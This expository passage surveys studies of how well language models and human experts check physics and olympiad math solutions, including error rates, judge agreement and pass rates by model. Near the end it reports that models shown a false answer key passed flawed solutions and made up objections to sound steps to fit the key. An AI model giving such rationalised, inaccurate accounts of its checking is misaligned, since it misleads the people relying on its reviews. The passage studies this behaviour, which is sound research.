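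In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight of these, the model had made the mistake while exploring or had repaired it. Seven mistakes were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the answer.

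The main argument failed in only two of the 154. One question, about how a mute changes a violin's sound, asked in part whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many of a system's characteristic values lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

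All 83 wrong answers in the collection had at least one false step, so a perfect check of the steps would have rejected them all. It would also have rejected 24 right answers and accepted the other 130, which gives a completeness of 84%. Finding a real mistake lowered the chance that the answer was right from 65% to about 22% (24 in 107). A mistake is strong evidence against the answer, but a reader who can show that it affects nothing later has no reason to reject the conclusion.

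### Finding the first wrong step

Real checkers are far from perfect. Two expert judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' collection, and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge independently has a chance *p* of being wrong, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *p*)^2 + *p*^2 = 0.904,

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. The true figure may be higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough to escape one judge is more likely to escape the other.

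People find it much harder to agree on where an argument first goes wrong than on whether it contains an error. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The location also depends on how the first error is defined. Yeadon and colleagues looked for the first false claim of any kind, whereas *FaithSieve* (2026) looks for the first step that makes a proof unreliable, which could exclude a harmless slip.

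In research, experts also have to judge how serious a flaw is. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some First Proof solutions fell close to the line between minor and serious flaws. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best single system scored six out of ten.

Models have become better at checking proofs since the first olympiad study, in which o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points and the experts gave them 0.9, even though o3-mini had been given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Later in 2025, GPT-5 judged 90.8% of Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs correctly, about as well as the experts. But in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct olympiad solutions and found that two human experts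 agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models agreed with the human grades. Planted errors may be harder to notice than a model's ordinary ones, and choosing a grade from 0 to 7 is harder than choosing between right and wrong.

Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the physics solutions without showing them the right answers. The table gives the share of solutions each model judged free of errors.

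| Checker | Passed when there was no error | Passed when there was an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 27% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 32% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 66% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8% | 3% | 2.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected nearly every solution, so its ratio is based on only about 13 solutions. A pass from Claude Fable 5 raised the chance that a solution was free of errors from 55% to about 81%, but about one in five of the solutions it passed still contained errors.

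On average, the eight models named the exact first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. The figure was 38% for the 19 solutions on which the physicists, a separate AI review and the final adjudication all agreed. If a model correctly reports a flaw but names the wrong step, a person trying to confirm the flaw may check a part that is fine.

Showing the models the right answer made them much better at rejecting solutions that ended in a wrong one, but there was no sign that it helped them find false steps in solutions with right answers. They seem to have compared the answers and relied less on the argument. To test this, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models a false answer key that matched a solution's wrong answer. The share of these solutions that they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 177 cases, a model had previously identified the exact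 false step without any key, and in 98 of those cases it passed the same solution when given the false key.

A false key that contradicted an error-free solution had the opposite effect: it raised the share of these solutions that the models flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models named a step within the argument as the mistake, although the reviewers had found nothing wrong there. So a checker's specific objection may itself be a rationalisation of a verdict that came from the answer key. False keys also misled better checkers. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when it had no key, but only 19% when it had a false key that matched the solution's answer.

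A checker can reasonably trust an answer key that is usually right, but a verdict based on the key reveals little about the argument. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 official answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A checker who judges the reasoning before looking at the key may notice such a mistake.
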